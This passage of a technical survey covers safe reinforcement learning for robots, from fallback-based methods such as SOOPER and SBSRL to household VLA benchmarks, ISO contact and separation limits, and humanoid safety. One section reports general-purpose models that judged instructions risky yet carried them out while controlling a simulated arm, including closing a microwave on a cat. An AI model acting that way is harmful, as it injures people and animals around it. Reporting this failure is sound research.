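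Suppose the fallback would earn at least 4 by taking a wide path around the tyres. A learner that triggers the handover receives 4. If a safe path between the tyres is worth 7, the learner does better by finding it and keeping control. If the fallback's path is the best available, the learner loses nothing by handing over. Training therefore favours keeping control only where the policy can outperform the fallback.

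SAILR, a method from Wagener and colleagues, also ends training runs when a backup policy steps in, but it applies a fixed penalty that the designer has to choose. If the penalty is too large, the learner avoids promising places near the limit of what the check allows. SOOPER instead bases the final reward on the fallback's estimated performance. Its learning problem also has no constraint, so there is no Lagrange multiplier to oscillate.

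A car that seeks only reward might still get stuck with its first safe route. To show that a better route is safe, it may need data from places that look unrewarding, such as a slow corner where it could learn how it slides. SOOPER therefore adds a bonus for visiting situations where σ<sub>n</sub> is large. A robot can learn something by heading for such places even if it never arrives. In *Safe Guaranteed Dynamics Exploration with Probabilistic Models*, Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues describe a framework that keeps learning along the way when uncertainty stops the robot from reaching its target.

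### The safety and regret theorems

Wendl and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the policy that SOOPER runs meets the safety budget in every episode. They also bound the regret over *N* episodes:

$$R(N)\le O\!\left(\Gamma_{N\log N}^{7/2}\,\sqrt N\right).$$

Γ is the *maximum information gain*, the most that a given number of observations can reveal about how the robot moves. It grows slowly if the motion is smooth, because each observation then reveals a lot about similar situations. The regret grows more slowly than *N*, as required for convergence, if Γ grows more slowly than *N*<sup>1/7</sup>.

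The proof splits the regret into the loss from imperfect planning and the loss from interrupting the best policy. In Wagener and colleagues' bound, the second loss could remain large because nothing ensured that interruptions would become rare. Wendl and colleagues argue that interruptions become rare under SOOPER because the check becomes less pessimistic as the model improves.

These results rest on strong assumptions. Random disturbances must follow a bell curve, and the motion, reward and cost must all change smoothly, at rates with known limits. The designer must also know a bound on how complicated the motion can be. The true motion must always lie within the model's margin of error. This is provable for Gaussian processes under these conditions, but not for the neural networks in the practical version. The fallback must also incur no more cost from any state than the best safe policy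 would, even in states the fallback would never reach on its own.

The regret bound is also too loose to predict how long learning will take. Even if Γ grows only logarithmically with the number of observations, the bound on the average gap per episode rises for about the first 500 episodes before falling.

Both theorems concern the average cost over many runs, but the check compares each run separately with the whole budget. In the two-route example, the fast route has an expected cost of 0.05, so under a budget of 0.01 the check would reject it every time, even with a perfect model. The robot would earn 6 per run instead of 6.8, and its regret would grow in proportion to the number of episodes. The regret bound therefore seems to hold only if every action of the best policy passes the check.

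The average cost can also exceed the budget. Suppose the budget is 5 and an action is equally likely to lead to a place where the fallback will incur a cost of 8 or to one where it will incur a cost of 1. The predicted cost is 4.5, so the action passes. If the car reaches the first place, the fallback takes over and the cost is 8. Otherwise, the policy may go on to choose an action with a predicted cost of 4.9, which brings the average over all runs to 6.45. This probably matters little when each step changes the predicted cost only slightly, as it usually does for a car that receives 60 commands per second.

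### Performance during learning and at the end

A regret bound covers the return lost over the whole of learning, while many other guarantees cover only the *simple regret*, the suboptimality gap of the final policy. A method can do better than another on one measure and worse on the other. Suppose the best safe return is 10 per episode and two cars each learn for 100 episodes. The first explores for 80 episodes with a return of 2, then earns 9.9 in each of the last 20, so its total regret is 80 × 8 + 20 × 0.1 = 642. The second earns 6 in each of the first 50 episodes and 9.5 in each of the rest, so its total regret is 50 × 4 + 50 × 0.5 = 225. The first car ends with the better policy, but the second earns much more return during learning.

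If total regret grows more slowly than the number of episodes, the robot can also perform well after learning. By picking one of its past policies at random for each run, it will come close to the best safe return on average. But a robot can end up with a good policy even if its returns during learning were low.

ActSafe, the algorithm of As, Sukhija and colleagues, resembles the first car. For a fixed number of episodes, it ignores the task and chooses the safe policy that will visit the most uncertain situations. It maximises reward only after those episodes. It guarantees safety throughout and a near-optimal final policy after a finite number of episodes. As, Sukhija and colleagues believe it was the first method of its kind to offer both guarantees for continuous states and actions.

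The theoretical version of ActSafe also shows how slowly a provably safe set can grow. It adds a new policy only if the pessimistic cost of a known safe policy, plus a measure of how differently the two policies act, stays within the budget. If the budget is 5 and the known policy's pessimistic cost is 3.8, that measure can be at most 1.2. If runs last 100 steps, the maximum cost is 1 per step, the noise level is 0.1, and costs and motion change by at most one unit per unit of command, the two policies' commands may then differ by only about 0.00001 at each step. The practical version uses a learned model that can work from camera images. In simulated tests, the practical version violated the constraints much less often than competing methods.

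Some algorithms stay safe during training without a fallback or a bonus for exploration. Mestres and colleagues prove that constraint violations stay within a limit throughout training if the first policy is safe. If it is not, violations shrink towards that limit. Wendl and colleagues criticise similar methods, including CPO, for neglecting how to collect the most informative data, so these methods can end up with a safe but suboptimal policy.

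### SOOPER in simulation and on the track

Wendl and colleagues first tested whether SOOPER stays safe when the real motion differs from the simulator. They trained prior policies in altered versions of five simulated tasks, including a race-car task, then let SOOPER, SAILR, CRPO and a method with Lagrange multipliers continue learning in the unaltered versions. The last two are standard ways to solve constrained problems but do not guarantee safety during learning.

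SOOPER stayed within the safety budget throughout learning on all five tasks. On each task, it performed at least about as well as any other method that stayed within the budget. Wendl and colleagues estimated each policy's average cost from 128 runs and repeated the training with five random seeds.

In another test, a cart had to swing up a pole while staying out of a forbidden range, and the policy received only small greyscale images. SOOPER met the safety constraint and came close to the best performance. In a further test, the prior policy for Point Goal was learned from 2 million recorded steps, without a simulator. SOOPER again met the safety constraint, and it outperformed the other three methods.

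As in the SPiDR trials, the real car had to reach a goal behind three tyres. The prior policy came from a simulator based on the car's physics. SOOPER then continued training with data from the track, in five trials with different seeds. By the end, it earned about twice the prior policy's reward, and its measured cost stayed within the budget throughout learning.

This is good evidence that a robot can keep improving on hardware without giving up safety. The doubling is harder to interpret because it depends on how cautious the prior policy was. Nobody knows the best safe return on this track, so the final policy's suboptimality gap is unknown. The track is also a controlled setting, where researchers can return the car to the start after each episode. Wendl and colleagues name learning without such resets as an open problem.

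### Testing each policy in many possible worlds

SOOPER's uncertainty penalty can make the car more cautious than it needs to be. Vignola and colleagues' algorithm, SBSRL, replaces the penalty with a direct test. It samples several complete models of the car's motion, all consistent with the data so far, and requires the policy to stay within a slightly reduced budget in every one. If the car hits a tyre too often in even one model, the policy is not allowed to run. As data accumulate, the sampled models become more alike and rule out fewer policies.

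The guarantee requires at least one sampled model to be close to the truth, which takes a very large number of samples. If 443 samples are enough for 95% confidence when the state is a single number, a state of four equally uncertain numbers needs about 1.5 billion. That model must also be extremely accurate. For runs of 100 steps with four state numbers, a noise level of 0.1 and a maximum cost of 1 per step, reducing the budget by 1 covers prediction errors of only 0.000005. Vignola and colleagues acknowledge that the required number of samples can be large but report that far fewer were enough in practice.

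To encourage exploration, SBSRL requires each policy to pass through situations whose total uncertainty reaches a minimum. This replaces an exploration bonus, whose weight the designer would have to tune. A policy that maximises reward often meets the requirement anyway, and then the requirement has no effect. When no safe policy can meet it, there is little left to learn, and the algorithm stops exploring.

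The final policy is then provably near-optimal, but only among the safe policies the car can reach through a continuous series of safe changes. Suppose the prior policy passes to the left of a tyre and the best route is on the right. Gradually shifting the path from left to right would drive the car into the tyre, so the car may never find the better route. SOOPER's theorem doesn't have this restriction, but it assumes more about the fallback, which must be as safe as the best policy on both sides of the tyre.

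In simulation, SBSRL came close to the best performance on pendulum and cart-pole tasks without breaking the constraint. A version that tested policies only in the average model broke the constraint on both tasks. On the pendulum, SBSRL found a near-optimal policy sooner than ActSafe did with three or five episodes of pure exploration.

Vignola and colleagues then ran SBSRL on a real race car that also had to drive around tyres, starting from recorded drives instead of a simulator. The policy sent 60 commands per second and received the five most recent measurements, 45 numbers in total, to help it handle delays in the motors and measurements. Over three seeds, the car improved on its prior policy and stayed safe throughout, while a version that used only the average cost estimate had higher collision costs during training. This comparison supports the central idea behind both methods, that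 the car must allow for errors in its model.

### How much real experience is necessary

A better starting point from the simulator should reduce the amount of real driving. Ni and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Constrained Meta Reinforcement Learning with Provable Test-Time Safety*, calculate by how much. They assume that the designer can train in many simulated worlds and that the real one comes from the same distribution. Their method works as follows:

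1. In the simulator, it finds a near-optimal policy for each of a set of representative worlds. It also finds one cautious policy that stays within the budget, with a margin ξ, in all of them.
2. On the real robot, it takes the candidate with the highest predicted return and uses it in a small share of episodes. The cautious policy runs in the rest.
3. It compares the average reward and cost with the predictions. If they disagree, it discards the candidate and tries the next. If they agree, it gradually increases the candidate's share.

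Leaving out logarithmic factors, a policy within ε of the best safe return requires an amount of real experience of the order of

$$\frac{C}{\xi^{2}\,\varepsilon^{2}\,(1-\gamma)^{5}},$$

where *C* is the number of representative worlds needed so that almost any possible real world is close to one of them. Ni and Kamgarpour also prove that, for the hardest distributions of worlds, no algorithm can manage with substantially less.

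*C* itself grows as the designer asks for more accuracy, because each representative world must lie within about ξε(1 − γ)³ of the worlds it stands for. If the worlds vary evenly in one unknown quantity, such as friction, halving the permitted gap ε doubles *C*, so it takes eight times as much data instead of four. With five unknown quantities, it takes 128 times as much. A smaller safety margin increases the data requirement in the same way.

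The benefit of simulator training therefore depends heavily on how many quantities are unknown. The best known comparable method without such training needs experience of the order of *S*²*A*/(ξ²ε²(1 − γ)⁶) for *S* states and *A* actions. For example, a problem might have 1,000 states, 10 actions, γ = 0.99 and ξ = ε = 1, with returns between 0 and 100. With one unknown quantity that varies across the widest possible range, *C* is about 500,000, and the simulator reduces the data needed by a factor of about 2,000. With two such quantities, *C* is about 250 billion, and the bound is about 250 times larger than the bound without the simulator. These figures ignore constant factors, but the sharp change shows why a designer should measure a robot's mass or friction where possible instead of leaving it to be learned.

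Ni and Kamgarpour tested their method only on a grid of 49 squares, where it learned faster than the alternatives and stayed within the constraint. Its notion of safety would be hard to accept on a real robot. If the cautious policy has a margin of 1 and γ is 0.99, the first candidate runs in about one episode in 200. This keeps the average within the budget even if the candidate is as unsafe as a policy can be, but as in the two-route example, a low average does not protect people nearby during a bad run. SOOPER suits a real robot better because its fallback can take over in the middle of any run.

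## Household robots that follow spoken or written instructions

A household robot gets a new task with every instruction, so its designers can't know every task before training starts. The same movement can also be harmless in one room and dangerous in another. Many such robots now run on *vision-language-action models* (VLAs), large networks that turn camera images and an instruction, typed or transcribed from speech, into robot movements. Developers usually start from a network trained on images and text, then train it to copy recorded demonstrations of tasks.

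Copying demonstrations gives the network no separate signal about safety. *SafeVLA* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) adds one by continuing the training through trial and error, with a limit on unsafe behaviour. It starts from SPOC, a model trained on millions of frames of expert demonstrations in simulated houses. SPOC receives images from two cameras and chooses among 20 actions, such as driving 20 cm, turning by 6° or 30°, moving the arm or picking something up.

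### Turning household accidents into costs

For training and testing, Zhang and colleagues built Safety-CHORES, a benchmark that uses 150,000 simulated homes and a library of 800,000 objects. It has three tasks: finding an object in the home (ObjNav), picking up an object within view (PickUp), and finding an object and picking it up (Fetch). The robot has at most 600 steps to complete each task.

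The benchmark's homes contain many places where accidents are likely, because a robot can't learn to avoid hazards it never encounters. The benchmark counts five kinds of violation.

| Hazard | What counts as a violation |
|---|---|
| Corner | A collision in a confined space |
| Blind spot | A collision with something the cameras showed earlier but no longer show |
| Fragile collection | Disturbing other items in a dense group while handling one |
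| Critical point | Dislodging an unstable object, such as a knife on the edge of a table |
| Dangerous equipment | Touching a listed item, such as a lit stove or a gas canister |

The simulator finds unstable objects by giving each object a tiny push and checking whether it moves. Every violation adds 1 to the safety cost. If a violation spans several steps, the cost is added at the last step.

These hazards were essential for training. When Zhang and colleagues trained the robot in one-room homes without them, its average cost on ObjNav was 5.0 instead of 1.9, and its success rate was 64.5% instead of 86.5%.

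### Training under a relative budget

Zhang and colleagues compared their method with FLaRe, which fine-tunes the same starting model for task reward alone. They set the safety budget at 20% of the violations per episode at which FLaRe settled. On ObjNav, FLaRe settled at 11.6, so the budget was about 2.3. This bases the budget on a measurement, but a less safe comparison robot would have produced a looser budget, and the procedure doesn't show that 2.3 violations per episode are acceptable in a home.

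Training uses PPO with a Lagrange multiplier. On ObjNav, the multiplier rose quickly at first, and the cost usually fell below the budget within about a million steps. The success rate rose fastest in that period, then improved slowly over the rest of the 15 million steps. The table gives success rates and average safety costs in homes the robot had not seen during training.

| Training | ObjNav | PickUp | Fetch |
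|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only (SPOC) | 43.0% / 13.5 | 86.0% / 10.3 | 14.0% / 14.0 |
| Reward alone (FLaRe) | 82.2% / 12.4 | 91.2% / 7.1 | 60.5% / 43.4 |
| Reward minus a fixed penalty | 75.0% / 4.8 | 91.8% / 7.5 | 45.0% / 18.2 |
| Safety budget (SafeVLA) | 86.5% / 1.9 | 92.8% / 0.4 | 63.7% / 8.1 |

Training for reward alone made the robot much better at Fetch but tripled its safety cost. SafeVLA kept the improvement and cut the safety cost by 81% compared with FLaRe. The paper's headline figure, an 83.58% reduction, is for costs summed over all three tasks, and two thirds of that reduction comes from Fetch. With SafeVLA, the robot still averaged eight violations per Fetch episode.

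### Why safety and success both rose

The large gains in success over the imitation policy reflect how often that policy failed: at 57% of ObjNav tasks and 86% of Fetch tasks. Further training could therefore improve it greatly with or without a constraint.

More surprisingly, SafeVLA also scored 2 to 4 percentage points higher than FLaRe. With about 170 to 200 test episodes per task, differences of this size could be due to chance. If they are real, FLaRe's policy was suboptimal, since unconstrained training could also have produced SafeVLA's policy.

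The safety cost may have helped the learner find a better policy. A robot that keeps bumping into a doorway wastes its 600 steps, and FLaRe's failed episodes tended to have higher costs (a correlation of −0.39 between success and cost). Penalising collisions then discourages behaviour that also hurts the task. This doesn't show that the constraint leaves the best achievable task performance unchanged, because neither the best unrestricted policy nor the best safe one is known here. Zhang and colleagues note that halving the budget might slightly reduce success.

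Zhang and colleagues also conclude, on thin evidence, that safety and success are largely unrelated in their trained policy. The correlation was −0.18 with a p-value of 0.014, which they treat as no correlation only because they set the significance threshold at 0.01.

In *SafeVLA-Bench*, a separate project from SafeVLA, Fan, Xu and colleagues (2026) collected pairs of successful runs from the same starting position, one safe and one unsafe, and trained π<sub>0.5</sub>, a widely used VLA, to prefer the safe one. The share of safe runs rose from 85.0% to 90.8%, while the success rate fell from 99.5% to 98.7%, averaged over three training runs. That fall is small enough that it could be due to chance, but because the success rate started so close to 100%, a large gain in both safety and success, as seen with SafeVLA, was impossible.

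### Unfamiliar homes and a real robot

Zhang and colleagues changed the colours, lighting and materials in the test homes. On ObjNav, the robot's safety cost rose to between 2.5 and 3.2, which was above the budget of 2.3 in every condition but far below FLaRe's cost in ordinary homes. On Fetch, new colours alone raised the cost to 15.3. The robot stayed much safer than its rivals but no longer met the budget it was trained for.

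SafeVLA did better in 81 other kinds of places, including shops and hospitals, where it averaged 1.0 violations per episode compared with 10.5 for FLaRe. Its success rate was only 39%, against 37% for FLaRe. When the researchers gave the robots goals that they almost never achieved, FLaRe's robot kept colliding with things and averaged a cost of 72. SafeVLA's robot averaged 2.2, often because it stopped moving after a while.

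They also ran a policy for the pick-up task on a real robot with two arms. The policy avoided obstacles much as it had in simulation, but they report no success rate or number of trials. A separate vision system first converted the camera images into object positions, so the test provides little evidence of how well the policy handles real images.

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERO-Safety*, looked more closely at which changes worsen performance. They trained eight VLAs on 19,664 collision-free demonstrations in simulation, and π<sub>0.5</sub> did best overall. When it had to move around obstacles on a table, unfamiliar objects raised its collision rate only from 2.7% to 3.3%, while a new layout raised it to 6.3%. In a grasping task, its success rate fell from 78.7% to 35.3% when objects lay in unfamiliar orientations. In many failures, the robot did not collide with anything but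 hesitated until time ran out or picked up the wrong object.

### Success without a single violation

SafeVLA's success rates include episodes in which the robot completed the task but broke something while doing it. *ShieldVLA* (Tayal and Nambi, 2026) counts an episode as successful only if it had no violations. By this standard, SafeVLA succeeded in 59% of navigation episodes and 34% of Fetch episodes. Its average costs were almost the same as in the original tests, so the two sets of results are probably comparable. If so, about a third of the navigation successes and nearly half of the Fetch successes in the original tests contained a violation.

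Tayal and Nambi blame the limit on average cost. Their method instead estimates the worst moment that lies ahead, as the FAITH filter does:

$$V(s)=\max_\pi\min_{t\ge0}\gamma^t\,\ell(s_t).$$

The margin ℓ is positive in a safe state and negative in a state that violates the constraint. A network learns this value for each action. Training optimises only the reward where the network predicts that the robot can stay safe, and only safety elsewhere.

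The margins come from a vision-language model, which answers questions about images in text and rates each training image on points such as the distance to the nearest obstacle. The finished robot runs without this model. ShieldVLA reached 68% violation-free success in navigation and 49% in Fetch, with average costs of 1.4 and 5.5. All its tests were in simulation. On Fetch, replacing the ratings with a plain collision signal raised violation-free success to 60% but also raised the average cost to 7.1, so the detailed ratings do not always improve task performance.

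ShieldVLA still relies on the policy to behave safely once training ends. *VLSA* (2025) criticises this reliance in SafeVLA and proposes a layer that corrects a VLA's movements at run time to prevent collisions, without retraining the model. *Your Model Already Knows* (2026) describes both this layer and a similar one by Brunke and colleagues, which handles constraints that depend on what the objects are. Both layers are control barrier functions like those used on the arms and legged robots, so they also require the positions of the relevant objects.

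### When the instruction itself is dangerous

A robot that never bumps into anything can still follow an instruction that puts a bottle of medicine within a baby's reach. To prevent this, it has to recognise that the instruction is dangerous with a baby in the room and decline it.

SafeVLA's reward depends on the instruction, but its safety cost depends only on the robot's situation and action. A robot told to turn off a burner would incur the same cost for touching the stove as a robot that drove into it. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their constraints are not linked to instructions or weighted by severity.

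A safety cost can cover some dangerous instructions if the designer describes the harm as a state that a simulator or sensor can check. *Look Before You Jump In* (Chang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) does this for 91 scenes in a benchmark of household hazards. For example, it records harm if a tissue box is resting on a burner that is on. But someone has to foresee each combination, and sensors may miss the fact that makes it dangerous. *Concept-Based Dictionary Learning for Inference-Time Safety in Vision Language Action Models* (2026) gives the example of a container that is harmless on a stove unless it holds something flammable.

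A budget on average cost can also fail to make a robot refuse dangerous instructions, because they are rare. Suppose one instruction in 100 is dangerous and obeying it costs 1. A robot that always obeys adds only 0.01 to its average cost, a small fraction of a budget of 2.3, and refusing would earn it no reward. Even if the designer raised the cost of obeying to 1,000, the robot could obey almost a quarter of the dangerous instructions and stay within the budget. Refusal therefore needs its own constraint, preferably a hard one.

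In *HazardArena*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026) paired safe tasks with dangerous ones that need nearly the same movements, such as handing a baby a toy or a knife. They trained four VLAs on only the safe tasks. As the models got better at these, they also completed more of the dangerous ones.

A low completion rate on dangerous tasks can also make a robot look safer than it is. In simulation, a VLA called π<sub>0</sub> completed 33% of these tasks but reached the point just before harm in 61%, so many of its apparent refusals were failed attempts.

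Chen and colleagues then added training examples in which the robot approaches the scene and withdraws without completing the dangerous act. On a real Franka arm, with a soft mannequin as the baby and 100 trials per condition, the share of dangerous tasks that π<sub>0</sub> completed fell from 39.6% to 0.4%. Success on safe tasks was 46.0% before and 47.4% after. This is strong evidence that a robot can learn to refuse dangerous tasks without getting worse at safe ones, at least for hazards like those in the training examples. In simulation, most of the remaining failures came from pairs that looked or sounded alike.

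They also tried leaving the VLA unchanged and having a vision-language model check the scene and the instruction while the robot worked. The checker caught every electrical and fire hazard but none of the threats to property, such as throwing away a wallet. It also wrongly stopped a third of the safe tasks in the fire category.

Training a robot for physical safety does not seem to make it safer when it is given dangerous instructions. Chang and colleagues tested the version of π<sub>0.5</sub> that Cui and colleagues had trained on collision-free demonstrations. It caused harm in 20.9% of dangerous episodes, compared with 19.0% for the ordinary version. Neither version ever declined to act. Fine-tuning the ordinary version on hazard-free tasks raised its rate of harm to 34.6%.

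General-purpose models recognise far more of these dangers, but often follow the instructions anyway. Chang and colleagues gave twelve such models control of a simulated robot arm. When asked directly, ten judged more than 87% of the dangerous instructions risky. When controlling the arm, only Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Argon refused more than 70% of the time, and even they caused harm in about a quarter of episodes. GPT-6 Astra, for example, correctly judged that closing a microwave door with a cat in the way was risky, then closed the door and hit the cat.

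The models did worst on poisoning hazards, such as medicine placed near a baby, where they caused harm in 61% of episodes and rarely mentioned the danger. A contact sensor would not detect these hazards. Reminding the models that the people and animals in the images were living beings reduced harm across all hazards from 37.4% to 30.4%. In IS-Bench, a household test that *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) reviews, prompting agents to reason about safety made them safer but lowered their task completion.

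## Robots that learn to work beside people

The household benchmark Safety-CHORES counts every violation as 1, no matter how hard the robot hits something. Factory safety rules use physical quantities instead, such as the force on a person's body or the distance a person can walk while a robot is still braking. These limits apply every time someone comes near, so a learning robot has to treat them as hard constraints.

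### The current standards

The main rules are in ISO 10218, a standard of the International Organization for Standardization. Part 1 covers the robot and Part 2 the complete installation, including the tool, the workpieces and the surroundings. The new edition of Part 2 (ISO, 2025) replaced the 2011 edition and includes most of the requirements of ISO/TS 15066, a separate specification for robots that share a workspace with people. That specification (ISO, 2016) remains current, but ISO decided in June 2025 to revise it. Machine Design's *Warning! Explicit Content* reports that it will become a standard of its own.

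The new Part 2 avoids the term "collaborative robot", because ISO holds that only an application can be collaborative. The same arm may be harmless when it stacks foam blocks but is dangerous when it holds a blade. A robot that learns to use a new tool therefore needs a new risk assessment, even if its body and speed limits stay the same.

In IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots*, Matthias Umbreit, who works on ISO's robotics committee, describes three ways for people and robots to share a workspace. A person can guide the robot by hand. The robot can keep its distance, which the standard calls *speed and separation monitoring*. Or the robot may touch people if the contact is gentle enough, which is called *power and force limiting*.

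### How hard a robot may touch someone

Contact limits depend on the part of the body and on whether it can move away. The motors can keep pushing on a hand trapped between a gripper and a table, whereas an upper arm bumped by the robot gives way, so the force lasts only a moment. IBF Solutions also distinguishes force limits, which matter most for broad or padded surfaces, from pressure limits, which matter most for sharp edges. A force of 150 N produces a pressure of 15 N/cm² when spread over 10 cm², but 300 N/cm² on an edge of 0.5 cm².

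A force limit is also a speed limit. In a simple model, soft tissue acts like a spring of stiffness *k* that absorbs all the energy of the impact. The peak force is then

$$F=v\sqrt{mk},\qquad m=\frac{m_{\text{robot}}\,m_{\text{body}}}{m_{\text{robot}}+m_{\text{body}}},$$

where *v* is the speed at which the two meet and the masses are those of the parts that move. Suppose both masses are 4 kg and the stiffness is 50,000 N/m. A contact at 1 m/s then produces a force of 316 N, so a limit of 150 N means a top speed of 0.47 m/s. If the robot picks up an 8 kg load, its top speed falls to 0.39 m/s.

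Most of the learned robots in the earlier sections had safety costs that did not account for any of this. The race car in the SPiDR trials came closest, since its cost was the kinetic energy at impact, but that cost does not depend on whether the blow lands on the face or the thigh.

### How far away a robot must stay

A robot that avoids contact can move faster if it can always stop before a person reaches it. Suppose a person and a robot are moving towards each other, the person at 1.6 m/s and the robot at 1 m/s. The robot needs 0.1 seconds to react and another 0.3 seconds to stop.

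- The person walks for the whole 0.4 seconds and covers 0.64 m.
- The robot continues at full speed while it reacts and covers 0.10 m.
- While braking, it averages half its speed and covers 0.15 m.

The robot therefore has to start reacting when the person is 0.89 m away, plus an allowance for sensor error. In general, the distance is

$$S=v_h\,(t_r+t_s)+v_r\,t_r+\tfrac12\,v_r\,t_s+e,$$

where *v*<sub>h</sub> and *v*<sub>r</sub> are the speeds of the person and the robot, *t*<sub>r</sub> is the reaction time, *t*<sub>s</sub> the stopping time and *e* the sensor error. A slower robot also stops sooner if it brakes equally hard.

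| Robot speed | Stopping time | Distance before sensor error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 m/s | 0.3 s | 0.89 m |
| 0.5 m/s | 0.15 s | 0.49 m |
| 0.25 m/s | 0.075 s | 0.31 m |

The last row uses the highest speed that the standard permits for its "reduced speed" function, according to IBF Solutions.

Most of the distance comes from the person's movement, which the robot cannot control. Each extra tenth of a second of reaction time adds 26 cm at full speed, so the 80-millisecond delay of the remote-controlled car in an earlier section would add 21 cm. The calculated distance will also be too short if the robot takes longer to stop than the designer assumed, for example when carrying a heavy part. Part 1 of the standard (ISO, 2025) therefore has clauses on safety functions that limit stopping time and distance.

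The effect on the task depends on how the robot responds to people. Suppose a robot hand travels 10 metres per work cycle, which takes 10 seconds at 1 m/s. A person is between 0.49 and 0.89 m away for 30% of the time and closer than 0.49 m for 10%. The cycle times below leave out sensor error and the time lost in braking and restarting.

| Behaviour | Cycle time |
|---|---|
| Full speed with nobody nearby | 10.0 s |
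| Full speed, stopping within 0.89 m | 16.7 s |
| Half speed within 0.89 m, stopping within 0.49 m | 13.3 s |
| Half speed all the time, stopping within 0.49 m | 22.2 s |
| A path 2 m longer that always stays 0.89 m away | 12.0 s |

If the longer path is the best one the distance rule allows, the rule adds 2 seconds to each cycle that no learning algorithm can remove. A robot that follows the short path and slows down near the colleague takes another 1.3 seconds. Those 1.3 seconds are a suboptimality gap, which the robot can learn to close.

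### A verified stop for a learning arm

In *Reducing Safety Interventions in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Thumm, Pelat and Althoff (2023) trained a robot arm to reach for targets near a moving person. A separate mechanism, called a shield, guarantees that the arm can stop in time. It works like the rollout filter on the simulated car, but accounts for every movement the person could make instead of simulating one outcome.

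1. The policy chooses where the hand should go next, and a planner turns this into a movement lasting several control steps.
2. At each control step, the shield plans one more step of this movement, followed by a complete stop.
3. It calculates all the space the robot might occupy during this short plan and all the space the person might reach in the same time. The calculation allows for measurement errors, disturbances and delays.
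4. If the two never overlap, the robot takes the step. Otherwise, it carries out the stop from the last plan that passed.

The arm starts at rest, so it always has a verified stop available. The proof assumes that a stationary arm is safe and that the person moves no faster than the model allows.

This check can be less restrictive than a fixed distance because it uses the robot's planned direction. Suppose the arm is 0.6 m from a person and moving away at 1 m/s. A fixed limit of 0.89 m would stop the arm, but this check lets it continue. The arm needs 0.4 seconds to stop. In that time the person can cover at most 0.64 m and the arm moves another 0.25 m away, so the two cannot meet before the arm is at rest.

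### Making the stops rarer

Emergency stops keep people safe, but they are abrupt and the arm takes time to recover. Thumm and colleagues check the policy's whole action in advance and, if it might lead to a stop partway through, change it in one of two ways. *Proactive replacement* tries random alternatives until one passes the check. *Proactive projection* keeps the hand close to the intended target, usually by ending the movement short of the space the person might reach. If neither finds a suitable action, the robot does something neutral, such as staying where it is, and the shield still guards against a collision.

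In simulation, the person followed recorded movements that began at random positions. With the shield alone, the trained arm made an emergency stop in 2.5% of the policy's steps, and in up to 7.5% early in training. Replacement and projection each reduced the rate to about 0.25%, or from ten stops to about one in a full 400-step episode. Replacement did not reduce the return, and projection reduced it only slightly.

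Thumm and colleagues also tried to train the policy to avoid stops by itself, with much less success. In one Safety Gym task, they penalised every stop by subtracting a fixed amount from the reward. A penalty of 0.01 had no effect, while with a penalty of 0.1 the robot avoided stops even when this kept it from doing its task. For the arm, they used a Lagrange multiplier to limit the number of stops. Even after an exhaustive search for good settings, that policy did not combine good performance with few stops.

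The policy may have had too little information to do better. It received the direction to its target and the distance to the person's head, but nothing about the person's hands or direction of movement. A policy with information about an approaching hand might learn to move out of the way in time.

On Safety Gym's Goal tasks, the shield prevented every violation, but it had the exact position of each obstacle, while the policy had only its simulated distance sensor. Projection again reduced the number of stops but slightly lowered the return. Replacement worked less well than it had with the arm, because random alternatives often failed the check too. In the Button tasks, the shield could not prevent the robot from pressing wrong buttons. A button can become wrong the moment the robot touches it, so even a robot that has stopped may be in violation. The Lagrange multiplier greatly reduced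 wrong presses in these tasks.

These results are good evidence that a learning arm can have a guaranteed stop and seldom use it. They do not measure how much the constraint reduces performance, because every arm in the comparison had a shield. Thumm and colleagues also ran the policies on a real six-joint Schunk arm and observed smoother movements and fewer stops, but they show this in a video and give no counts.

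The shield rules out all contact with a moving arm. A looser version could allow contact if the arm were certain to be moving slowly enough when it touched the person to meet the limit for that part of the body. This would let people and robots work more closely together, but the shield would need reliable information about where each part of the body is.

### When a robot cannot simply switch off

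A humanoid lacks the safe resting state that Thumm and colleagues' proof requires. Its motors keep it balanced even when it stands still, so it may fall if they lose power. If a rigid pole 1.7 metres tall topples from upright, its top hits the floor at about 7 m/s, 28 times the standard's limit for reduced speed. A humanoid would not fall exactly like a pole, but limits on how fast it walks or moves its arms do little to make a fall safe.

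The American company Agility Robotics makes a two-legged warehouse robot called Digit. According to the company's *Built for the Real World*, the third generation of the robot still had only a remote emergency stop to provide functional safety, meaning protection that depends on a control system working correctly. In a later version, according to heise online's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit*, the motors keep their power during an emergency stop until the robot has come to rest without falling, which engineers call a category 1 stop. This works only if the robot can still balance, so it may fall anyway if the emergency is a broken leg motor or a fault in the balance controller.

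Agility presented its next model, Digit 5, in September 2026. Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026) reports that earlier Digits had to work behind barriers, while the new one is meant to work near people without them. It uses sensors and AI to detect people, gives visible and audible warnings before it moves, and stops or sits down to avoid a collision. Daniel Diez, Agility's chief business officer, argues that a warehouse cannot hold 150 robots if each needs its own plexiglass enclosure. For humanoids, then, much of the performance lost to the safety constraint comes from the floor space that barriers take up and the jobs they rule out.

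Sitting down makes sense because a seated robot is less likely to topple, but it takes time. If the robot needs 0.1 seconds to react and two seconds to sit, a person walking at 1.6 m/s covers almost 3.4 m before the robot is seated. The robot would have to start sitting while the person was still several metres away, and in a busy aisle it might rarely get any work done.

Koetsier (2026), in *Agility Robotics Wants To Make 500 Humanoid Robots Safe, Not Just One*, describes two additions from a separate company, FORT Robotics. A supervisor can stop a robot with a handheld device, and sensors around the site can extend what the robot detects. These sensors could help where shelves block the robot's own view.

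In an interview for McKinsey's *Meet your robotic coworker*, Agility calls safe operation near people a hard problem that it has solved. The launch reports give no stopping times, contact forces or share of people the robot fails to detect to support that claim. eWeek's *Digit v5 Humanoid Robot Targets 20-Hour Workdays With Rapid Charging* gave December 2026 as the expected date for early units to reach customers, with wider use after Agility had gathered safety data. Koetsier later gave 2027 as the delivery date.

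### Missing standards and a new European law

ISO 10218 does not fill this gap. Part 2 excludes household robots and service robots in public places. Even in a factory, it does not cover the hazards that arise when an arm travels on a mobile platform.

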